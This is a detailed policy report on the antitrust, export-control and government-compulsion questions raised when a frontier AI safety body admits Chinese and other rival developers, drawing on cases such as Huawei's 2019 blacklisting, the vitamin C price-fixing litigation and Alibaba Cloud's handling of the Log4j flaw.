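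The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

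The plaintiffs also point to meetings between company representatives since July, and to a statement that month in which executives complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

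The case is probably weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Elon Musk's post "Dario is right" expresses an opinion, and an executive can share an opinion with a competitor without promising to do anything. Altman went further, and the plaintiffs say he committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. If the meetings since July produced a promise to delay models, the companies would be in serious trouble. If they only discussed how to test models, the case would look much weaker.

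By 3 October, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint, and the court had not yet certified a class of subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline suggests, the administration thinks the companies want to keep out competitors. FTC Chair Ferguson has also doubted their sincerity because they are asking for more regulation and for permission to limit development among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation.

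Some senators were more sympathetic. Gold reported in September 2026 that they had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The first argument for an exemption is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to stop. Uncertainty about the law can also deter them from legal cooperation. Guidance from the agencies would help, but only Congress can reliably prevent private lawsuits like *Buist*.

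Felstead supports a more limited exemption, for sharing information. He sees merit in a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The bill would do for AI risks roughly what the 2015 Act does for cyber threats. Its main clause isn't limited to private entities, so it could in principle cover a Chinese member.

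Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that companies will use safety as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead mentions one existing option, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A president seems unlikely to use it for an agreement with DeepSeek.

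In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to create a special exemption. The most common view was that ordinary antitrust law could handle genuine safety work, but that guidance or a prompt business review would help. One expert noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies or courts could lawfully trade competition for safety.

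The opponents of new legislation are more convincing about warnings and standards, which the law mostly allows already. The case for legislation that lets competitors agree to pause is much stronger, since neither guidance nor a business review can make an illegal agreement legal. But a law that required a pause would solve that problem without leaving competitors to decide among themselves when to stop. The current administration doesn't seem to want to give the companies either kind of law.

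### What a Chinese member changes

The Sherman Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American commerce. A Chinese company that agreed with OpenAI to delay a model for American customers could therefore be just as liable as OpenAI. If the Chinese company only received a description of a flaw, it would face the same low risk as any other member.

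Including a Chinese company could make an illegal agreement more expensive for the other members. Each company that takes part in one is liable for all the damage, and the Supreme Court decided in 1981 that a company that pays can't make the others contribute. If the Chinese company had few assets in the United States and refused to pay, the American members might have to pay for the damage from its sales too.

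Admitting Chinese companies would also leave customers with fewer alternatives if members agreed to slow down. Customers could switch to DeepSeek or Moonshot only if those developers stayed outside the agreement. Including every leading developer would make a pause more useful for safety but also more harmful to competition, because no leading developer would be left outside it.

#### European and Chinese competition law

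An American exemption wouldn't protect companies in Europe. EU law bans agreements between competitors that restrict competition in the EU, wherever the companies come from, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned up exhaust. The companies met the legal minimum but agreed not to compete on exceeding it. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it could face a similar case.

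Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on standards will normally be acceptable under EU competition law if anyone in the affected market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A body that excluded Chinese companies would lose this safe harbour, but the Commission would still have to show that the exclusion harmed competition.

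China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output, restrict the development of new technology or boycott another company. It also covers agreements made abroad that restrict competition in China. Companies can seek an exemption for joint research, common standards and some public-interest work, so ordinary safety cooperation has a good chance of being legal. An agreement to pause would again be the hardest to defend.

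Another concern is whether the Chinese regulator is independent. In February 2025, it announced an investigation of Google on the day new American tariffs took effect, then dropped it that September. An American member with business in China would have to consider that Beijing might use competition law to respond to a decision it disliked, such as the expulsion of a Chinese company.

#### The vitamin C case

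A Chinese company that joined an illegal agreement might be able to argue that its own government forced it to, a defence that American members lack. The best-known test of this argument began in 2005, when American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing the price of vitamin C and limiting exports. The manufacturers said Chinese law required them to coordinate, which they had done through a Chinese trade association, and China's commerce ministry told the American court the same.

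The trial judge wasn't persuaded, and in 2013 a jury found against the two manufacturers that had not settled, leading to a judgment of about $147 million. An appeals court overturned it in 2016, ruling that it had to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law because the account was reasonable. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It sent the case back, saying that American courts should treat a foreign government's statement with respect but don't have to accept it. In 2021 the appeals court examined Chinese law for itself, decided by two votes to one that the law had required the manufacturers to fix prices, and ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's sovereignty.

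So the defence can succeed, but it took the manufacturers 16 years. It wouldn't help an American member, which China hadn't forced to do anything. It would also apply only if the law required the conduct, and a hint from an official wouldn't be enough. A Chinese AI company that used it would be telling the court that its government controlled its conduct in a body where it was supposed to act independently, and the other members would probably want to know what else the government had told it to do.

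### When keeping a company out becomes a boycott

A safety body can also break antitrust law by excluding competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let member newspapers make it harder for their competitors to join the news agency. In 1961 the Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue the American Gas Association, which had refused to approve its product. The manufacturer said that the association's tests weren't objective, that some of the manufacturer's competitors influenced the results, and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for unapproved heaters.

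In 1985 the court became more cautious, ruling that expelling a company from a cooperative isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something competitors need. Judges would therefore ask how much exclusion from an AI safety body harmed a company. Missing a workshop would do little harm, but losing a certificate that banks and hospitals required could drive a developer out of part of the market.

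The Canadian developer Cohere made a version of this complaint when its chief executive accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". The legal claim is premature, because the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI hasn't refused Cohere a certificate and large companies can write a standard together without forming a cartel. But the worry is reasonable. If three companies wrote the tests, controlled the certificate and persuaded customers to demand it, they could raise costs for smaller competitors, even without intending to.

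A Chinese developer could bring a similar claim but would probably find it harder to win. The body could point to export controls that limit what it may send to Zhipu, or to evidence that an applicant had distilled members' models. Both are reasons to restrict particular information, and evidence of distillation might also justify refusing membership. Neither would obviously justify denying a certificate to a company that is not on an export-control list and whose model had passed the same public tests as the others. Cohere would have a stronger claim than a Chinese developer, because the members could hardly call Canada a security threat.

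The body could reduce this risk by offering its safety certificate to non-members. It could publish its standards, test any developer's model on the same terms, and let independent people hear appeals. Members would still choose whom to tell about unpublished flaws in their models, but a company they turned away could at least show that its model met the body's safety standards.

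## Can a member company keep the body's information from its own government?

A company that promises a safety body to keep information confidential can't guarantee that its government will never get it. Chinese companies have fewer ways to refuse their government than American ones, which can go to court and sometimes win. But the US government has also used its legal powers to collect safety test results from American companies, and in 2026 it blacklisted one that turned down its terms.

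A government can influence a company through ownership, people inside the company, legal compulsion or informal pressure. Critics often lump these together as "state control", though they work quite differently:

| Route | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State funds hold stakes in some AI developers | Rare, but the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
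| People inside the company | Communist Party committees | Former officials on boards, staff with security clearances |
| Legal compulsion | Duties to help intelligence agencies, hand over data and report software flaws | Surveillance orders, warrants, subpoenas and emergency economic powers |
| Informal pressure | Public punishment for telling foreigners first | Threats to contracts, requests for "voluntary" commitments |

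### Owners and insiders

Ownership is the most visible way for a government to get a company's information, but probably not the most important one for confidential warnings. Chinese state funds have bought "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes are usually about 1% and can come with a board seat. Several city governments' funds have also invested in Zhipu. A state-appointed director would see budgets and plans, but board papers rarely contain details such as a working jailbreak.

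The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate it. This organisation usually has less formal power in a private company than in a state-owned one, but it gives officials someone to contact. An engineer who belongs to the party may feel obliged to answer their questions, though there is little public evidence on how often that happens.

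American companies also have government ties. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). These ties don't show that anyone passes competitors' secrets to the government, but American lawyers who worry about the party secretary at Alibaba should expect Chinese lawyers to have similar concerns about Nakasone.

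### What Chinese law can demand

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", though only "in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. A company that passed a warning from the Forum to an intelligence agency might therefore not be allowed to tell the Forum it had done so. Another provision lets the agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to a summary by China Justice Observer (2020). Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

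The Data Security Law of 2021 deals more directly with compelled disclosure, a government's legal power to make a company hand over information. When the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, companies have to cooperate. The agencies must get approval first, but the law doesn't require a judge's warrant. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Alibaba could easily afford that, so it would probably worry more about its licences and its relations with regulators.

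China requires companies to report flaws in their network products even if the government hasn't asked about them. Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that three agencies issued the rules in July 2021 and put the industry ministry in charge of overall supervision. Companies must submit their reports to the ministry's platform within two days, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The ministry shares the reports with the police and the national cyber emergency team.

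The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that hackers working for the Chinese government could use these reports before anyone had fixed the flaws. According to B2B Cyber Security, its analysts even suspected that the ministry's database was the source of a steady supply of new attacks. That would be hard to prove, since hackers rarely reveal how they learned of a flaw. But the risk is real, because the government receives the reports early and also runs hacking operations.

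A Chinese company has no clear duty to report a flaw in another company's product, such as OpenAI's model. However, the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If Alibaba received a warning about OpenAI's model and the attack also worked on its own Qwen models, Alibaba would have found a flaw in its own product and, if the rules cover jailbreaks at all, would have two days to report it. If the American companies needed two weeks to fix the problem, the ministry could know about it for 12 days before they finished.

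### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The best-known case under these rules began on 24 November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Chen had followed the usual practice of telling a product's developer first.

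China's industry ministry heard about the Log4j flaw from a third party on 9 December, 15 days after Apache did, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

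The rules may not have required Alibaba Cloud to report the flaw. Israel Defense's *An Alibaba security analyst discovered the Log4j flaw* relayed an explanation from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the rules require companies to report flaws in their own software but only encourage them to report flaws in other people's. The ministry could have answered that Alibaba's own products used Log4j. Either way, the punishment pressured companies to do more than the rules clearly required. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who called the punishment a warning to other technology companies.

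A Chinese engineer told an American organisation first, and the ministry found out two weeks later from someone else. Supporters of admitting Chinese companies can cite this as evidence that information doesn't automatically reach the Chinese government. But the next engineer will know what happened to Alibaba Cloud and will probably tell the ministry sooner. Microsoft has since limited the advance warnings it gives some Chinese partners.

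### The dispute over article 7

Scholars disagree about how much article 7 changed. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law went beyond earlier duties to help catch spies by obliging people to help with spying too. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, concluded that the law wrote down existing practice but also added significant new principles.

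The telecoms company Huawei relied on a narrower interpretation. In 2018 its Chinese lawyers told the US telecoms regulator that the law didn't let agencies order a company to plant backdoors. They argued that agencies could demand help only within the law, and the next article requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights and interests.

Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this missed the point. He argued that companies had no independent court to protect them from unlawful demands, so officials hardly needed article 7. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law centre has also argued that people put too much weight on the article.

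If article 7 were the main problem, Beijing could solve it by exempting AI safety bodies. But if Clarke is right that officials can pressure a company whatever the law says, members would have little reason to rely on such an exemption, or on a lawyer's opinion that Alibaba may legally refuse.

It is hard to tell how often companies refuse. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. So big companies can resist, at least when the data is commercially valuable and the request doesn't come from the security services. If the Ministry of State Security asked a company for information, the company's refusal or compliance would probably stay secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

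### What American law can demand

The US government also has broad powers to collect information, particularly about foreigners. The version of section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that Congress renewed for two years in April 2024 let the government make American service providers help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approved the general procedures but not each target. If a Zhipu engineer in Beijing had emailed the Frontier Model Forum through an American email service, the NSA could have targeted those emails for foreign intelligence.

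Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid American warrant covers any data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are abroad. Moving a safety body's files to Singapore would therefore not protect them if Google or Microsoft ran the servers. The government still needs a warrant or another legal order to get data from the provider, but it could also subpoena the body itself.

American officials have already compelled companies to disclose safety information. In January 2024 the Biden administration said it had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. California then passed a law in 2025 that gave large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. The California law is more limited than the Chinese flaw-reporting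 rules, but it also gives a government information that the public may never see.

The biggest difference from China is that American companies can fight their government's demands. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI eventually unlocked it without Apple's help. In 2008 Yahoo challenged a surveillance demand in a secret court, lost, and had to comply. The government later released many of the documents, but if Yahoo had belonged to a safety body, the other members wouldn't have known about the demand at the time.

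### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Refusing the US government can do a company serious harm, as Anthropic learned in 2026, although that dispute was about how the Pentagon could use its model Claude, not about handing over secrets. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

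On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give in. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

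Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and by then argued only that it couldn't trust the company.

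On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without any hostile motive. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA. CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce American suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had meant the law for deliberate sabotage.

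The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the military faces real uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

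Anthropic was able to refuse publicly, sue, and win one of its two cases, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company under that much pressure might hand over information about a competitor's jailbreak to avoid another dispute with its government.

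Hegseth's ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with Anthropic could also have disrupted the Frontier Model Forum. Google and Microsoft both sell to the Pentagon, so their lawyers would have had to ask whether working with Anthropic in the Forum counted as doing business with it. Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban.

### The White House Accord

The government later asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, among other controls. Trump called it "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of later laws.

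In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* concern each company's own controls, and none requires a company to give the government what it learned from competitors.

The Accord matters for foreign membership mainly because US intelligence and defence officials help oversee it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before its blacklisting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the administration's plan, Clayton may also permit the industry to set up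 a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A Chinese company that joined would then belong to an organisation that America's top intelligence official had approved.

### What a Chinese company would fear

A Chinese company would have good reason to think that anything it told an American safety body could reach the NSA. In 2014 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. The NSA has also kept software flaws secret so that it could exploit them. For years it used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers then stole the tool, and in 2017 other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If Zhipu told the body about an unfixed weakness in its model, it would have to trust that no American agency would exploit that weakness.

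Honest safety reports could also be used against the company that wrote them. If Zhipu, which is already on the US Entity List, told a safety body that its newest model could break into well-defended networks, other developers would get a useful warning, but American officials would also get evidence for further restrictions. A company in that position might report only harmless problems.

A member company could also get into trouble with its own government for what its staff tell the body. In 2023 China widened its legal definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. State security might question an engineer who described a weakness in a Chinese model at a meeting in San Francisco. Chinese companies would probably want official permission before sending anyone, which would give the government a say in what their staff discussed.

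### Does a company have to stay out because its government can compel it?

Governments almost everywhere can compel companies to hand over information. In January 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and this wasn't treated as a reason to exclude British companies from American safety bodies. Beijing's power to compel Chinese companies is often given as a reason to exclude them, but that argument also needs the premise that the government would use the information to harm the other members or their customers.

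That premise is strong for secrets that someone could use in an attack. An intelligence agency that learned of an unfixed hijacking method could use it to steal data from American companies, and one theft would be enough to cause serious damage. Even if a member resisted nine demands out of ten, giving in to the tenth could harm the other members more than its warnings had helped them.

The argument is weak for material the body plans to publish. If a draft standard will be on a public website in June, the Chinese government gains little by reading it in March. It might learn which problems worry American developers, or use a member to argue for weaker rules, but other members can see those arguments and vote against them. Keeping Alibaba out of this work would protect almost nothing and give it less reason to follow the standard.

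A cautious body can assume that **a member's government knows whatever the member receives**, so it doesn't have to argue about which companies would resist government demands. Before sending a document to Alibaba, an American member would ask whether it would be willing to give the same document to China's Ministry of State Security. Alibaba would ask the same about the NSA before sending anything back. Export and anti-sanctions laws would still apply.

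Adopting the rule doesn't imply that any company is spying, and the rule still works if a company's owners or its government's laws change. A confidentiality agreement is a poor substitute, because a contract can't cancel a legal duty and a secrecy order may stop the member from disclosing what happened. The body could still use one to deter ordinary leaks and carelessness among staff.

The rule's main drawback is delay. Some governments will never ask for a particular warning, and some companies would refuse if asked, so the body will sometimes withhold information it could have sent safely. In the meantime, a Chinese hospital using a vulnerable model could suffer an attack that a warning would have prevented.

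## How did technical standards bodies treat blacklisted members?

Technical standards bodies mostly kept their blacklisted Chinese members. Several restricted Huawei in May 2019, then lifted the restrictions within about two weeks. The US government later changed its export rules so that American companies could work with blacklisted companies on public standards. A frontier AI safety body could probably rely on that change when writing standards, but not when sharing most of its confidential warnings.

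### Huawei in May 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send them almost any unpublished technology. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees that write standards for phones, wireless networks and memory chips, so those committees had to decide quickly how to treat them.

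The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-registered association that publishes research journals and the main Wi-Fi standard, was the first to get into trouble. Its guidance of 22 May let Huawei employees remain members, speak at open conferences and vote on the association's business. But they couldn't review a paper before IEEE had accepted it, or join technical discussions closed to the public. An unpublished manuscript might be controlled technology, so showing it to a reviewer from Huawei might be an export. Huawei also couldn't order IEEE merchandise, such as sweatshirts or coffee mugs, from the United States, because the Entity List covers ordinary goods too.

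Researchers in many countries objected, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE's president, Moura (2019), told members in *A message from the IEEE President* that it had acted fast to protect its volunteers from "significant penalties" and had since asked the US government how far the restrictions went. After those talks, on 2 June, IEEE (2019) let Huawei's staff edit and review papers again. It also dropped its explicit ban on them joining technical discussions in closed leadership meetings, though it still told people to consult their own lawyers about private conversations.

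IEEE's standards work carried on almost as before. The IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued on 23 May, allowed a listed company to attend public meetings, propose technology and keep its vote. The association relied on the exclusion for published information. In a set of answers the next day, IEEE explained that a meeting counted as open if the fees were reasonable and qualified people could attend and take notes.

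Three industry groups also restricted Huawei or lost it as a member for a few days:

- The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies wireless products, said it had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's part in activities that the order covered, without revoking its membership. Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) reported that the group's website listed Huawei as a member again by 29 May, with no statement explaining why.
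- The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, had "modified" Huawei's status to comply with the order. Early reports said it had thrown Huawei out, and Engadget's *Huawei's SD Association status was temporarily 'modified'* (2019) had to correct them. The association blamed a technical problem for Huawei's disappearance from its website.
- JEDEC, which writes standards for computer chips, said Huawei had withdrawn voluntarily, according to iPhone in Canada's *Wi-Fi Alliance, SD Association Limit Huawei’s Access to Future Standards*. Huawei was back by 29 May.

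None of the three bodies said it had expelled Huawei, and the law didn't require them to expel it. FIRST, a cybersecurity group whose members exchange unpublished warnings, suspended Huawei later that year.

### Why companies went quiet

The exclusion for published information clearly covers finished standards and open meetings. But engineers also work out standards in private emails and small groups, and they share test results that never appear in the final text. In 2019 it was unclear how the rules applied to that work.

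INCITS, an American body for information technology standards, had a committee meeting the following week. Barra, who ran its standards operations, warned members that the situation was "fairly unprecedented" and that its lawyers might not have an answer in time. Each member would have to decide for itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols, similarly advised worried contributors to ask their own lawyers. IEEE thought its closed executive sessions were unlikely to include controlled technology, but couldn't promise that they never did. Silence was the safe advice because only companies that spoke risked prosecution.

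On 22 May 2019, BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export rules, issued a temporary licence that let American companies develop 5G standards with Huawei. The licence lasted until August 2020 and didn't cover other blacklisted companies. *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a BIS rule from July 2024, describes how American companies then stopped sharing information in standards bodies because blacklisted companies took part, and how the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

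The silence put American companies at a commercial disadvantage. When their engineers don't argue for their designs, other companies choose the technology, and American manufacturers may have to change their products to fit. Some companies also found it hard to know when they were allowed to speak, because standards bodies often don't record who employs each participant. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

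The restrictions also harmed safety. Another organisation said it had lost the chance to receive urgent information about cyber incidents and software flaws because of them. A third pointed out that listed companies, some of them very large, find security flaws themselves and might keep them secret if other members shut them out. This is the best argument from the Huawei episode for admitting rivals to a safety body, since a body that excludes a big developer also loses whatever that developer has found.

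BIS's admission that the controls had damaged American interests is fairly strong evidence that they had, because BIS enforces the controls and would normally have reason to defend them. However, BIS gave no figures for how many proposals or warnings were lost, and the organisations that complained wanted looser rules.

### The exception for standards work

BIS fixed the problem in three steps. It first let companies, in June 2020, release some low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if they did so in a recognised type of standards organisation. Companies complained that the definitions were still too narrow.

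In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to most other listed companies and to some encryption technology. It also based the permission on what the participants were doing rather than on the kind of organisation involved. The permission still excluded more than 400 organisations that BIS had listed since 2020 under other provisions, so American companies had to keep checking who was in the meeting and which provision applied to them.

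In July 2024 BIS took qualifying standards work out of the export rules altogether, so it no longer matters which export-control list a participant is on. Three conditions apply, which are set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*:

1. The company must release the information for a "standards-related activity". This includes writing, revising, interpreting or applying a standard, and checking whether products meet it. A standard is any document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, for common and repeated use.
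2. The information must be EAR99, the category for the least sensitive items, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some encryption and spacecraft technology also qualifies.
3. The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it.

The third condition requires only the standard to become public, so engineers can discuss a rejected design or a failed test with Huawei even if those details are never published.

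An American company still can't use the exception to send Huawei advanced chip technology, physical goods, or advice unrelated to a standard. The exception also doesn't affect Treasury sanctions.

Standards bodies mostly welcomed the change. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance took the change as confirmation that the rules didn't restrict its members' standards work. One trade group thought the exception still covered too few kinds of technology.

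The exception still appears to be in force. It is in BIS's text from June 2025, and Linux Foundation guidance written after November 2025 treats it as current law. BIS amended the same part of the regulations on 19 November 2026, but its summary of the changes covers chips, data centres and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, not standards. BIS issued the 2024 rule as an "interim" rule, without the usual public consultation beforehand, and could probably withdraw it just as quickly.

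### Would a frontier AI safety body qualify?

A frontier AI safety body could use the exception for some of its work. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that the exception depends on the activity, not the type of organisation, so the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI wouldn't have to become traditional standards bodies to use it. A procedure for testing AI agents or a common format for incident reports would fit BIS's definition of a standard quite easily.

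Applied to the jobs that such a body might do, the conditions give roughly these answers:

| Activity | Does the exception cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a public standard for testing models | Probably | Members intend to publish the standard |
| Telling a developer why its model failed a published test | Probably | Checking products against a standard counts |
| Writing a safety guide that only members can read | Probably not | The guide isn't published |
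| Circulating a new jailbreak in confidence | Usually not | Members share it to fix their models, not to write a standard |

The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in reply to one organisation that the guide could count as published if anyone interested could pay a fee and join. The Forum admits only frontier developers that meet its safety criteria, so its private guides would not count as published on that basis.

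It is harder to say whether the exception covers confidential warnings. The Linux Foundation believes that it covers disclosing a security flaw if doing so helps companies comply with a standard. That is a reasonable reading, because BIS took standards work out of the export rules in response to complaints that the old rules were holding back warnings about flaws. But BIS didn't say that every such warning counts as standards work. It also didn't add general exchanges of information among members about emerging issues to the definition, though other organisations had asked it to. A channel for sharing every new jailbreak looks much more like one of those exchanges than like standards work.

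An American developer that found a way to make AI agents hand over passwords would probably need a licence to email the unpublished details to Zhipu. But if members were writing a public standard for testing agents against such attacks, the developer could probably show the attack prompt and test code to the drafting group with Zhipu present. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping records, such as minutes, to show that participants meant to publish the standard.

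A body shouldn't stretch this rule by calling its whole warning system a standards project, because the release has to be for work on the standard, and BIS could ask why the group needed to see a particular exploit. Some hacking technology wouldn't qualify because BIS controls it for national security reasons. Even a legal release could be unwise, since criminals could use the prompt if it leaked before members had fixed their agents.

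### Nokia and the O-RAN Alliance

The gap in the 2020 rule affected the Finnish company Nokia the following year. Nokia belonged to the O-RAN Alliance, a group based in Germany that writes specifications so phone companies can combine radio equipment from different suppliers. Five operators, including AT&T and China Mobile, founded the group in 2018. In August 2021 Nokia paused its technical work there because some of the Chinese members were on American blacklists. One was the chip designer Phytium, which the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List that April.

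Nokia is Finnish, but American export rules apply to American technology in any country, and Nokia does a lot of business in the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had permitted standards work with Huawei but not with Phytium. Nokia therefore faced a real legal question, although most other members kept working under the same rules.

The alliance changed its participation documents and procedures in September, and Nokia said it would return. Nokia had paused out of caution because the law was unclear. The pause lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that one nervous member can disrupt a standards body even without a government order. Under the 2024 exception, Nokia would have had much less reason to stop.

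### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V is a free design for the basic instructions that a computer chip understands. It began at the University of California, Berkeley. A foundation in Delaware maintained the standard, and its members included Huawei and Alibaba as well as American companies. The foundation announced in November 2019 that it would move to Switzerland and completed the move in 2020.

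The US government hadn't restricted the foundation, but its members had watched what happened to Huawei and feared that Washington might one day cut them off too. That fear decided this case. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that members around the world would feel more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the United States.

American members were still bound by American law after the move to Switzerland. A company in California still needs a licence to send controlled technology to a listed company, even if both belong to an organisation based abroad. This posed little risk to RISC-V because it publishes its specifications. The move didn't end the political argument either. In 2023, several members of Congress urged the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V that might help China.

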